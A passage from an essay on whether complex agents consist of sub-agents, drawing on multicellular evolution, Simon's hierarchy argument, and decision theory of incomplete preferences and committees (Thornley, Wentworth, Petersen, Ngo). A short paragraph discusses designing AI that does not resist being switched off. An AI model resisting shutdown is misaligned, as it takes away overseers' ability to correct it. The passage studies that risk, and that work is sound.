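Cells in the middle of large clusters should also have trouble getting nutrients, because diffusion carries nutrients only a short way. Large groups of microbes usually grow only at their surface. A more recent paper, *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast*, reports that the large clusters still grow exponentially, because the cells' metabolism drives flows that supply them. The experiment on Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, showed that changes in its activity can produce useful, heritable new multicellular traits.

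*Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that selection by settling does not imitate any particular pressure in nature. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how easily a transition can start than of how the ancient transitions started. It is also doubtful that a snowflake cluster is an agent. It grows, sinks and breaks, and ascribing goals to it doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't predict from the mechanics of its branches. *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life* (Michod, 2007) describes the units on either side of a major transition as evolutionary individuals. Something that reproduces and evolves as a unit can be well on its way to becoming such an individual without pursuing any goals.

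### From stable parts to sub-agents

If Simon's argument is sound, complex things will usually have stable parts, but these parts need not be agents. Ten cogs that stay together while Hora answers the phone have no goals or information. Simon even counts a diamond as a very flat hierarchy of carbon atoms. To conclude that complex agents are made of smaller agents, one needs the further premise that an agent's stable parts must be agents themselves.

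There is a decent reason to believe that complex living agents must be assembled from simpler ones. A set of cogs lasts until something pulls it apart, but a cell survives only by feeding, repairing itself and avoiding harm, and its lineage lasts only if it reproduces. Before cells joined bodies, each had to do all of this alone. The parts available for building something larger were therefore agents, at least by the standards Levin applies to cells.

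But not every part of an organism has a history like this. The first cells arose from interacting molecules, which had no such range of abilities. Livers and brain regions never lived alone either. They formed when the cells of an existing body grew different from each other. In McShea's example, a row of identical teeth evolves into incisors at the front and molars at the back. Such parts come from dividing up a whole rather than joining things that already worked separately. The cells of the woman who can't decide whether to get up for a run descend from free-living agents, but her wish to stay in bed doesn't, so the cells' history gives no reason to call that wish a sub-agent.

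A complex agent could also be made *from* simpler agents without being made *of* them, because the parts may have stopped being agents. A table, for example, is made from a tree but does not contain one.

### Suppressing conflict among the parts

Cells that can divide may do so at the body's expense, as tumour cells do, and a body that could not limit this would not last long. Organisms have several ways of limiting it.

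Most animals begin life as a single cell. This bottleneck makes all the cells of a body close genetic copies of each other, so natural selection favours a gene that makes one cell reproduce less if the body as a whole reproduces more. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* reports that *obligate* multicellularity, in which cells can no longer survive and reproduce on their own, has evolved only in groups that form by cell division. Falandays and colleagues describe how, in slime moulds, unrelated cells that have been living alone gather into one body, and many of them stop reproducing.

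Snowflake yeast has a genetic bottleneck without any special adaptation for it. Because of how the branches grow, the cells in each piece that breaks off descend from a single cell, so a cluster usually contains only one genotype. Yeast can also form flocs, which are clumps of separate cells that stick together. Flocs are closer to Simon's picture of parts that meet and combine, and they reach a visible size more easily than snowflakes. Yet *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes an emerging consensus that growth from a single cell is the better foundation for complex organisms.

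Many animals also set aside a germ line early in development, which consists of the cells that will give rise to eggs or sperm. A mutant skin cell may still outgrow its neighbours, but its descendants die with the body. Another method is policing. Immune cells kill some abnormal cells, and honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. (People who are in conflict can sometimes write a contract that merges their preferences, but cells can't.)

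None of this shows that the parts are no longer agents. A bottleneck gives the cells the same evolutionary interests and a germ line makes it pointless for most of them to compete, but neither makes a cell less able to sense its surroundings and respond, just as two employees who want the same thing are still two agents. Policing doesn't prove that the parts still have goals of their own, because things without goals are also removed when they are defective, as when a factory throws out faulty spark plugs.

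### What cells lose in a body

Separately, there is some evidence that cells have lost abilities. McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, found that the cells of animals and land plants had significantly fewer kinds of internal parts than protists, which are eukaryotes that live as single cells.

To count the parts of a cell, McShea defines a part as a set of elements that interact strongly with each other and more weakly with everything else, which is close to Simon's idea of a subsystem in a nearly decomposable system. Because these interactions are hard to measure, he relies on visible signs. Mitochondria count as parts because they are separate objects, junctions between cells because their composition differs from that of the surrounding membrane, and the temporary arm of an amoeba because of its shape.

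McShea proposes economy as the explanation. A free-living cell has to feed, defend itself and reproduce, whereas a cell in a body can leave most of these jobs to other cells. Natural selection then removes parts that the cell no longer uses. Human red blood cells are an extreme case, having lost all their internal structures. McShea thinks the same thing happens one level up, to the individual animals in a colony. He also connects the loss of parts with a loss of autonomy, which he calls "machinification", but describes his argument for this connection as "vague, hand-waving, and improbable-sounding".

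His caution seems right, because the number of kinds of parts is an indirect measure of agency. A cell could lose half its kinds of parts and still respond flexibly. Some white blood cells crawl after bacteria and swallow them, much as an amoeba hunts. Cancer cells multiply and spread as if they lived alone, which suggests that bodies suppress some of their cells' abilities without removing them. Falandays and colleagues report that Dennett and Levin have together proposed modeling the body's cells as intelligent agents. Levin measures a cell's intelligence by how well it can find its way through a space, which may be physical or more abstract, such as the possible patterns of gene activity.

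How useful it is to treat a cell as an agent probably depends on the cell. Asking what a white blood cell is chasing is a quick way to predict where it will go, but asking what a red blood cell wants adds nothing to a description of how it carries oxygen. Red blood cells are by far the most common cells in the human body. So the body seems to contain sub-agents, but most of its cells may only be descended from agents, not agents themselves.

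If McShea is right, the trend is also awkward for the view that complex agents are made of agents. Cells lose parts as the body becomes more specialised and takes over more of their work, so the most complex organisms would tend to have the least capable cells. The evidence for nested agents would then be best in simple organisms, such as snowflake yeast, which are the least clearly agents as wholes.

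### Agents designed or trained as a whole

Simon later made his conclusion conditional, writing that we should expect hierarchies in a world where complexity had to evolve from simplicity. The chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* opens with this passage and recommends designing AI agents as hierarchies. This is sensible engineering advice, but a layer in such a design can be a simple controller with no goals of its own.

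Engineers are rarely in Tempus's position. When they train a neural network, they usually start with a complete network and make many small adjustments to it. They can save a copy at any point, so if they are interrupted, they lose only the work since the last copy. This makes the effective p very small, and when p is small enough, Tempus's method is faster.

Simon's own example from problem solving also suggests that progress doesn't require separate components. Suppose a safe's lock has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly must test half of the 100^10 possibilities on average, or 50 billion billion. But if each dial clicks at its correct setting, she needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 trials. Simon says a partial result, such as a dial that has clicked, plays the role of a stable subassembly. But a lock with three dials set correctly is an earlier state of the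 whole lock, not a component made separately and then installed.

The argument therefore requires stable intermediate stages, which can be cruder versions of the whole. Snowflake yeast clusters, for example, became 20,000 times larger through mutations that gradually changed how they grew, not by joining with other clusters. The yeast consisted of complete, working clusters on every day of the experiment. A trained network can also improve gradually while remaining a complete, working network.

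Some experiments have tested whether a whole system develops separate parts, or modules, as it evolves towards a goal. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) describes how Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and neural networks on a computer. When the goal stayed the same, the systems did not develop modules, and systems that started with modules soon became less modular. When the goal switched between tasks that shared subgoals, modules appeared and evolution went faster. Changing the goal at random did not produce modules.

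A simpler model gave the same pattern. In it, an individual is a matrix A that turns inputs V into outputs, which should match the targets U, and its fitness is

F(A) = F₀ − c‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

The first penalty is for large entries in the matrix, weighted by c, and the second is for errors. The individual counts as modular if its large entries lie in blocks along the diagonal, as in Simon's matrix of heat flows. Neither penalty directly favors blocks. The matrices did not become modular when the goal stayed constant. They did when the goals changed but shared subgoals, and they became less modular again once the goals stopped changing.

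Lorenz and colleagues add that the best solution to a problem is often not modular. Modular designs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so searching only among them is much faster but excludes most of the alternatives. This speed matters most when circumstances keep changing, and less for an agent that engineers optimise for a long time on one fixed task. But trained networks often face many tasks that share subtasks, and these conditions are closer to the ones that did produce modules. Only studies of the networks themselves can settle what they contain.

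But even if a trained network has modules, they need not be sub-agents. The cells that first formed bodies were agents because they had to survive on their own before they joined, but the modules of a network trained as a whole never had to survive on their own. The argument from assembly applies when engineers build a system from AI agents that already work separately, but that system has sub-agents because its builders chose to use them, not because they had to.

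## The view that a consistent agent can be a committee

Simon's argument is about how complex agents come to exist, but some decision theorists arrive at the idea of sub-agents by asking which patterns of choice nobody can exploit. Some of these patterns fit a group whose members have vetoes better than they fit a single decision-maker.

The usual argument for a single will starts with someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. If she holds a banana, she will pay a penny to swap it for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to get the banana back. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. Writers on AI safety have often concluded that a sufficiently capable agent will maximise expected utility, because any other agent could lose resources in a similar way.

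In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) denies that anyone has proved this. The best-known theorem about representing agents as expected-utility maximisers, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four axioms and doesn't involve exploitation. One axiom, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences has neither attitude towards some pairs of options, and it doesn't obviously lose anything as a result.

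Such a gap is easily mistaken for indifference, but Thornley distinguishes the two by slightly improving one of the options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first once it contains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

### A committee with vetoes

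In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that we should expect an agent made of sub-agents to have preferences with gaps. His example is an agent that prefers any pizza topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to one, but has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom and will keep whichever it has. Nobody can pump money out of this agent, because its preferences are acyclic, meaning that no series of swaps it likes leads back to where it started. But it has no utility function in the usual sense. Such a function would assign each pizza a single number, which would either rank one topping above the other or tie them. A tie would mean the agent was willing to swap the two back and forth for free, which this agent won't do.

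Wentworth suggests treating the agent as a committee of two, in which each member can veto any change. One cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushroom. If the first number is the utility of the pepperoni member and the second that of the mushroom member, the pizzas have these coordinates:

- cheese: (0, 0)
- pepperoni: (1, 0)
- mushroom: (0, 1)
- both: (1, 1)

The committee makes a swap if it raises at least one member's number and lowers neither. So it will swap cheese for anything else, and either single topping for both. The first member vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushroom because that would lower his number from 1 to 0, and the second member vetoes the reverse.

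Such a committee exists for any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. It can have one member for each complete ranking of the options that agrees with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers B to A, every member does too. If the agent has no preference between them, some members rank A higher and others rank B higher, so someone vetoes a swap in either direction.

This method usually produces a committee with many more members than necessary. The order dimension of an agent's preferences is the size of the smallest committee that can represent them. It is 1 for an agent that can rank everything and 2 for the pizza agent. Suppose there are three toppings, and the agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when the first has all the toppings of the second and at least one more. There are eight possible pizzas, and the order dimension is 3. With ten toppings there are 1,024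 pizzas, but ten members are enough. If there are infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

The vetoes are essential. Suppose instead that three members decide by majority, and that they rank the fruits apple-banana-cherry, banana-cherry-apple and cherry-apple-banana. A majority prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, so the committee will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the fruit it started with. The company that opened a factory over its finance department's objections isn't a committee in Wentworth's sense either, because finance had no veto. The runner fits his description better if, like the pizza agent, she keeps whichever option she has, so that she won't leave her bed for a run but won't go back to bed once she is out running.

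### Path dependence and markets

Wentworth is mainly interested in agents whose preferences depend on how they got where they are. Someone might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. We can still describe her preferences as fixed if we split New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". But she cannot exchange one of these states for the other, so she has no preference between them. This description turns path dependence into a missing preference, which a committee can represent.

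His favourite example is a financial market, because markets are famously hard to exploit. What a market will accept depends on how its traders' wealth is distributed, which someone who sees only the prices doesn't know. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) with two traders, Alice and Bob, who own p peppers and m mushrooms each. Their utilities are

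U_Alice = log₁₀ p + ½ log₁₀ m

U_Bob = ½ log₁₀ p + log₁₀ m

At the same price, the market can accept or refuse the same offer depending on who owns the goods. When a mushroom costs three peppers, Alice stops trading once she has six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob stops once he has one and a half. (Soares reverses these ratios, so the offer used here also differs from his.) Suppose someone offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts, because any offer above about 49,700 peppers makes her better off. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses, because he would need at least 90,000 peppers.

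A market is a committee of its traders. It accepts an outside trade if the traders can divide the proceeds so that none of them is worse off. They will never agree simply to redistribute their wealth, because whoever lost by it would object. As they trade, some get richer than others, so whether the market accepts an offer may depend on its past trades.

### Sets of utility functions

Economists had come to a similar result much earlier. In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought it inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a requirement of rationality. He began the search for a version of expected utility theory without it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard axioms correspond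 to a set of utility functions, provided that the set of prizes meets a mathematical condition (it must be a compact metric space, as any finite set of prizes is). The agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B if and only if

Σ P_A(o) × U(o) ≥ Σ P_B(o) × U(o) for every U in the set.

This is Wentworth's committee with each member calculating expected utilities. The pizza committee would swap a cheese pizza for a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom, which is worth 0.5 to each member. It wouldn't swap a pepperoni pizza for the same coin toss, because the pepperoni member's expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.5.

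Wentworth's argument covers only choices between outcomes that are certain. He conjectured that under uncertainty, a path-dependent system that nobody can exploit would be a committee whose members have their own probabilities and utilities, and he called this a wide-open problem. Robert Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) bears on part of this problem. It removes completeness from a set of axioms for choices where nobody knows the probabilities in advance. The result is a set of expected utilities, only one of which has to combine a probability with an ordinary utility function. In the others, the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Nau had to strengthen another axiom to make every member of the set an ordinary agent with beliefs and desires.

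These economists didn't need to assume that anyone's mind contains several parties. A single person who cares about both taste and health, but has no rate at which to trade one for the other, also has a set of utility functions.

### Why the committee might unite

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Soares had persuaded him that a committee with vetoes misses gains that its members could all share, even if nobody can pump money out of it. In Soares's dialogue, someone offers the committee two trades. In the first, Alice would lose a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms, so Alice vetoes it. In the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms, so Bob vetoes it. If they accepted both trades and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would end up with an extra pepper.

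They don't even need to be able to pay each other. Suppose the market will be offered one of two equally likely trades. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other reverses their roles. If they agree in advance to accept whichever comes, each can expect to gain almost $500,000.

Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, turned this into a general argument. John and David have to share a pizza, and their utilities are as follows:

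| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With both vetoes they keep what they have, so David's expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they sign a contract waiving both vetoes, they will end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

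This contract doesn't always work. If the chance of starting with mushroom is only 1/4, John will rarely have to give up mushroom for anchovy, while David will often have to give up anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to let chance decide who waives a veto. If John always waives his and David waives his with probability 1/3, both do better than before:

| Chance of mushroom, anchovy | Contract | David expects | John expects |
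|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | Neither waives | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | Both waive | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | Neither waives | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | Both waive | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | John waives, David waives with probability 1/3 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The probability of 1/3 keeps the overall chance of anchovy at 3/4, because John's waiver adds 1/4 and David's subtracts 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The net effect is only to replace a 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, which both prefer.

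Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any preferences they call strongly incomplete, meaning that there is an option B the agent prefers to A and a third option C it can't compare with either. The agent then adopts a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. It chooses the probabilities so that it ends up with C as often as before but gets B instead of A more often.

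If no such trio exists, the options fall into ranked groups, with no preferences inside a group. One can number the groups in order and use the numbers as utilities. Wentworth's original four pizzas are like this, since pepperoni and mushroom form one group between cheese and the pizza with both toppings. The agent's preferences over them have a utility function if a tie means that the agent keeps what it has. To make the case strongly incomplete, one would need to add an option, such as a slightly better pepperoni pizza that the agent still can't compare with mushroom.

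So strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the members can always gain by signing another contract. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee has reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. They add that if real markets can't be described as a single maximiser, as most economists believe, then traders are missing gains they could all share, and someone could get rich by arranging the contracts for a fee.

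### When the members cannot agree

Wentworth and Lorell admit that their argument isn't rigorous. One of their worries is that the members may disagree about which offers are likely. In the pizza example, let m and a be the chances of starting with mushroom and anchovy, and let j and d be the probabilities that John and David waive their vetoes. David gains 2 when they swap mushroom for anchovy and loses 1 when they swap anchovy for pepperoni, and for John it is the other way round. The contract therefore changes their expected utilities by

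David: 2mj − ad

John: 2ad − mj

If John thinks mushroom and anchovy are equally likely, he will sign only if d is at least half of j. If David thinks the chance of mushroom is just 10%, he will sign only if d is at most two ninths of j. No pair of probabilities satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell reply that people with different beliefs can also bet with each other or sell each other insurance, which might make a deal possible again, but they don't prove that it would.

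They also worry that bargaining could fail. Suppose John and David agree that the chance of mushroom is 1/4 and that John will always waive his veto. Any d between 1/6 and 2/3 benefits both of them. David would like it to be close to 1/6, and John would like it to be close to 2/3. If they can't settle on a number, they both keep their vetoes and neither gains anything. Even if they do agree, the argument doesn't determine which single maximiser they become. (A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi restricts what a group's utility function can look like, which matters more to those who see agents as coalitions.)

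A third difficulty is that the members think ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade, they consider only whether the next pizza is better than the one they have. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David should want a mushroom pizza to trade, whatever they think of its taste. Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing the utilities with the value of holding each pizza at a given time, including what one could later trade it for. Alternatively, the foresight might come from a designer, evolution or the training of an AI system, while the agent itself remains short-sighted.

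### Agents that plan ahead

Thornley replied that the contract beats only one rule for making decisions with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. He had already described a better rule, which is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Suppose the woman with the egg swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for an egg and a bill for one dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something worse than she started with. Under Thornley's rule, she can swap the egg for the album but must then refuse the egg with the bill.

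This rule never forces her to act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she had turned down A, and the rule now forced her to choose C over B because B is worse than A, although she prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything she could get by turning down A would then be worse than A, so if she had looked ahead, she wouldn't have turned it down.

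Wentworth's veto rule also avoids this trap, because it never lets her swap the egg for the album. But if she could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, the veto would still block the first swap, and she would miss out on the dollar. John and David would have the same problem if they held a mushroom pizza and could swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. An agent that looks ahead would make both swaps, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It doesn't need a contract to do this, and it still has no preference between mushroom and anchovy when no further swap is available.

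An agent that can't look ahead also won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might have a reason to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but that is a different claim from saying that capable agents will complete their own.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable, meaning that it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. This holds, even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen, if it reasons backwards from the end of its plans and follows a rule Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It rejects any plan that is worse than another, either now or as judged at an earlier choice, and picks freely among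 the rest. Its preferences need not even be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

Petersen argues that such an agent's choices need not gradually commit it to behaving like a utility maximiser. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. He also considers agents that keep discovering options they had never thought of, whose choices do commit them to some extent. But if the agent can compare options within a class but not across classes, it always remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

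In the discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the rule merely moves the problem to the beginning, since the agent picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, which a utility maximiser with a strict preference would not do.

Wentworth and Petersen disagree partly because they want different things from incomplete preferences. Thornley proposed using such preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. An AI with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown has no reason to spend resources on preventing either. Wentworth wants to know whether the AI will actually keep behaving as if it has no such preference, while Petersen's results concern which plans the agent regards as acceptable. Petersen agrees that these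 results aren't enough on their own to make an AI safe to switch off.

He also pointed out that his results don't depend on sub-agents, because his agent is a single agent whose preferences have gaps. He thinks that if someone instead built an agent out of several parties with vetoes, collusion between them would be a major obstacle to preserving the gaps. I think this difference explains much of the dispute. John and David have reason to sign a contract because they are two people who can each make promises and be better or worse off, whereas an agent that merely behaves like a committee may have no members who could sign one.

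### Describing a committee and finding one

Wentworth's theorem concerns which swaps an agent accepts, and many mechanisms could accept the same ones. The pizza agent could be a short program with a list of the five swaps to make: cheese for pepperoni, cheese for mushroom, cheese for both, and either single topping for both. It would refuse the other seven possible swaps, so its choices would exactly match the committee's. But the program would have no sub-agents, because no part of it would want pepperoni, and treating the list's entries as having goals wouldn't help anyone predict what it does.

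The committee's choices also don't reveal who its members are. In the committee above, the pepperoni member doesn't care about mushrooms. Suppose he instead wanted mushrooms as long as he lost no pepperoni, and the other member wanted pepperoni as long as that meant losing no mushrooms. The committee would accept the same swaps. A third member who wanted as many toppings as possible would also be undetectable from outside, because she would never veto anything the first two had approved. Dubra and colleagues proved that their set of utilities is unique in a precise sense, but this doesn't determine the number of members, because adding someone whose utility is the average of two existing members' utilities doesn't change what the committee accepts.

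The order dimension therefore measures a property of the agent's preferences, not the number of its parts. Twenty people with vetoes have an order dimension of 1 if they all have the same preferences. For the same reason, the 2023 argument is weaker evidence against sub-agents than its title suggests. If John and David sign their contract, an observer can describe their pizza orders with one utility function, even though they are still two people.

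A defender of sub-agents might appeal to evolution. If an organism really consists of parties with vetoes, its preferences stay acyclic when a mutation changes what one party wants. Without such parties, a mutation could easily produce a cycle and make the organism waste resources. Evolution could therefore improve organisms with sub-agents more easily than others. But this is a conjecture about which mechanisms are easy to evolve, and it would need evidence from actual organisms, which the theorem can't provide.

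Soares and Wentworth discuss the same issue near the end of the dialogue, where Wentworth remarks that no argument will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy with each other on better terms. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, although he expects highly capable AI systems to be good at both. If Wentworth is right that an animal's organs share out energy as a market does, the animal may keep its gaps, and so resemble a committee, because its organs aren't intelligent enough to make contracts.

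In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines an AI that could scan a complete map of a human brain's connections and calculate which preferences it contains. He would bet that the AI would find several optimisers negotiating with each other, though he expects neither this picture nor a single-optimiser picture to be complete. A person's choices alone couldn't settle the bet, because a single optimiser with gaps in its preferences could make all the same choices, but psychologists have other evidence about whether the mind has such parts.

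## The view that agents are coalitions at every scale

A committee with vetoes can block a change but cannot choose a better method of deciding unless its members sign a contract like John and David's. Some researchers want a single theory of how sub-agents settle on such methods, one that covers the parts of a person, the people in a company and the companies in an economy.

Jan Kulveit calls this subject hierarchical agency and thinks it is roughly where the study of conflict was before game theory. People had learned a lot about strategy from wars, gambling and board games, but few suspected that the same mathematics could describe all three.

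Kulveit asks three things of a theory. First, it should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract can't vote at the next level up. Second, the theory should be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels. Some people, for example, suppress many of their own motives, which Kulveit calls an "internal dictatorship". He would like to be able to define what it means for a whole agent to be kind to its sub-agents rather than suppress them. Third, the objects should represent intentions. He thinks Cartesian frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, go in roughly the right direction but represent actions better than beliefs or goals.

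Kulveit describes the theory he wants but doesn't supply it. In 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, sketched a candidate that he called coalitional agency. In this theory, an agent is made of sub-agents that compete and cooperate, and these are made of smaller sub-agents. He credits the broad idea to Minsky. The smallest sub-agents have very narrow jobs, such as picking up a cup within the next second, and for them planning and habit are nearly the same. Ngo approaches the theory from two starting points, utility maximisers and neuroscience.

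### Adding up utilities

If several expected-utility maximisers merge into one, what will the new agent want? John Harsanyi's theorem gives the standard answer. Suppose the members and the group all maximise expected utility and agree on the probabilities, and the group likes one option at least as much as another whenever every member does. Then one can write the group's utility function as a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights:

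U_group(o) = w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + … + w_nU_n(o)

Ngo thinks this is too rigid, and illustrates the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who share some cakes. Each values cake linearly, so a tenth cake is worth as much as the first. If there are ten cakes, Alice gets x of them and her weight is w, the merged agent's utility is

U = wx + (1 − w)(10 − x) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

With w = 0.6, the weighted sum is 4 + 0.2x, so Alice gets all ten cakes. With w = 0.4, it is 6 − 0.2x, so Bob gets them all. With equal weights, it is 5 for every x. The merged agent then doesn't care who gets the cakes, so anyone could persuade it to give them all to Alice by offering it an extra crumb.

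Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cakes. But the merged agent can't prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes, because the toss's expected utility is an average of the outcomes' utilities. Whoever lost the toss would also want to back out of the deal.

Garrabrant responds to cases like this by rejecting the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. The axiom implies that an agent that is indifferent between giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob must also be indifferent between either of these and a coin toss to decide who gets everything. An agent could instead maximise the product of its members' expected utilities, as in John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. The product is 10 × 0 = 0 if one of them gets everything for certain, but 5 × 5 = 25 if they toss a coin or split the cakes equally. Such an agent can value fairness,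 which a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities leaves out.

One critic replied that Ngo hadn't taken linear utility seriously. If Alice values cake linearly, she will trade five certain cakes for a 50% chance of eleven. Suppose she and Bob have $10, and a cake will cost $1 for one of them and $2 for the other, with equal probability. If they take $5 each, each expects (5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.75 cakes. If they merge with equal weights, the merged agent will spend everything on whoever can buy cakes for $1, and each expects 10/2 = 5. If each extra cake is worth less to them than the last, a weighted sum of their utilities doesn't give extreme results. When utility is the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights split ten cakes evenly between Alice and Bob.

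### Why the members might lie

Ngo agreed with these points, but said the approach fails if bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. The merged agent needs to know its members' utility functions, and usually it can only learn them by asking. Suppose Alice and Bob both have square-root utilities but Alice reports double hers. The merged agent then maximises 2√x + √(10 − x) and gives her eight of the ten cakes instead of five. Bob can't detect this from her choices, because doubling a utility function doesn't change the choices it implies. If he doubles his report too, they each get five cakes again, but their reports are no longer meaningful.

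The deal in which whoever is cheaper to feed gets everything has other problems. Bob might exaggerate how much his cakes will cost to bargain for a larger weight. If Alice finds out she will never get another cake, she will want to leave. One of her friends might also offer the merged agent cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them, paid for partly with money that would have been Bob's.

A procedure is incentive-compatible if each member does best by following it honestly. Ngo's example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. The example doesn't quite fit, because a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can exploit them. Suppose Alice cuts a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Bob cares only about chocolate. She can offer him a piece with slightly more than half the chocolate and keep nearly three quarters of the cake. But the rule lets each of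 them guarantee themselves at least half the cake's value, by their own standards, without trusting the other.

Ngo lists several other simple procedures. Sub-agents could each take sole responsibility for one type of decision, choose at random who decides, vote between two options, or let one of them pick another to delegate to. He expects sub-agents to bargain over procedures instead of outcomes because they can't foresee every situation they will face. For example, Alice and Bob can agree on who cuts even though they could never write down what to do about every possible cake.

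But a procedure has no beliefs or goals. If Alice and Bob become a rule for cutting cakes, the rule is no more an agent than Kulveit's contract, and it can't join a larger coalition. Ngo's other route is meant to solve this problem.

### Goals as stubborn predictions

Active inference is a neuroscience theory that treats goals as a kind of belief. It builds on predictive coding, which describes the brain as a stack of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lower layer sends back the errors. A picture may look like random blotches until someone says there is a dog in it. The higher layers then predict a dog, and the lower layers suddenly detect its outline.

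When an agent's prediction conflicts with what it senses, the agent can change the prediction or change the world. It revises most beliefs, but some are so rigid that it is easier to act until they come true. On this theory, these rigid beliefs are the agent's goals. The runner gets out of bed because her brain predicts that she will be out running, and the prediction overrides the resting state of her muscles.

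Goals in this theory are probability distributions over outcomes, and one can convert them into utilities by taking logarithms:

U(o) = log P(o)

If the runner's brain predicts a run with a probability of 0.9 and a morning in bed with a probability of 0.1, the utilities of these outcomes are about −0.1 and −2.3. With utilities defined this way, an active inference agent maximises expected utility, leaving aside the value of gathering information. Kulveit also likes the theory because it represents nearly everything as one type of object, roughly a belief, and lets influence run both up and down.

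Ngo objects that active inference makes one level special, because the parts of an agent simply cooperate while separate agents can compete, bargain and deceive, though he says his understanding of active inference is incomplete. He thinks the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal of the same agent, so any goal that can learn from experience will learn to avoid such conflicts or win them. He therefore defines a sub-agent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger agent. A sub-agent might contain only someone's beliefs and desires about a single object if the standard of consistency is strict, or be an entire ideology if it is looser.

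### Markets, auctions and ballots

To make an active inference agent robust to competition among its sub-agents, Ngo proposes a different mechanism for each of three jobs.

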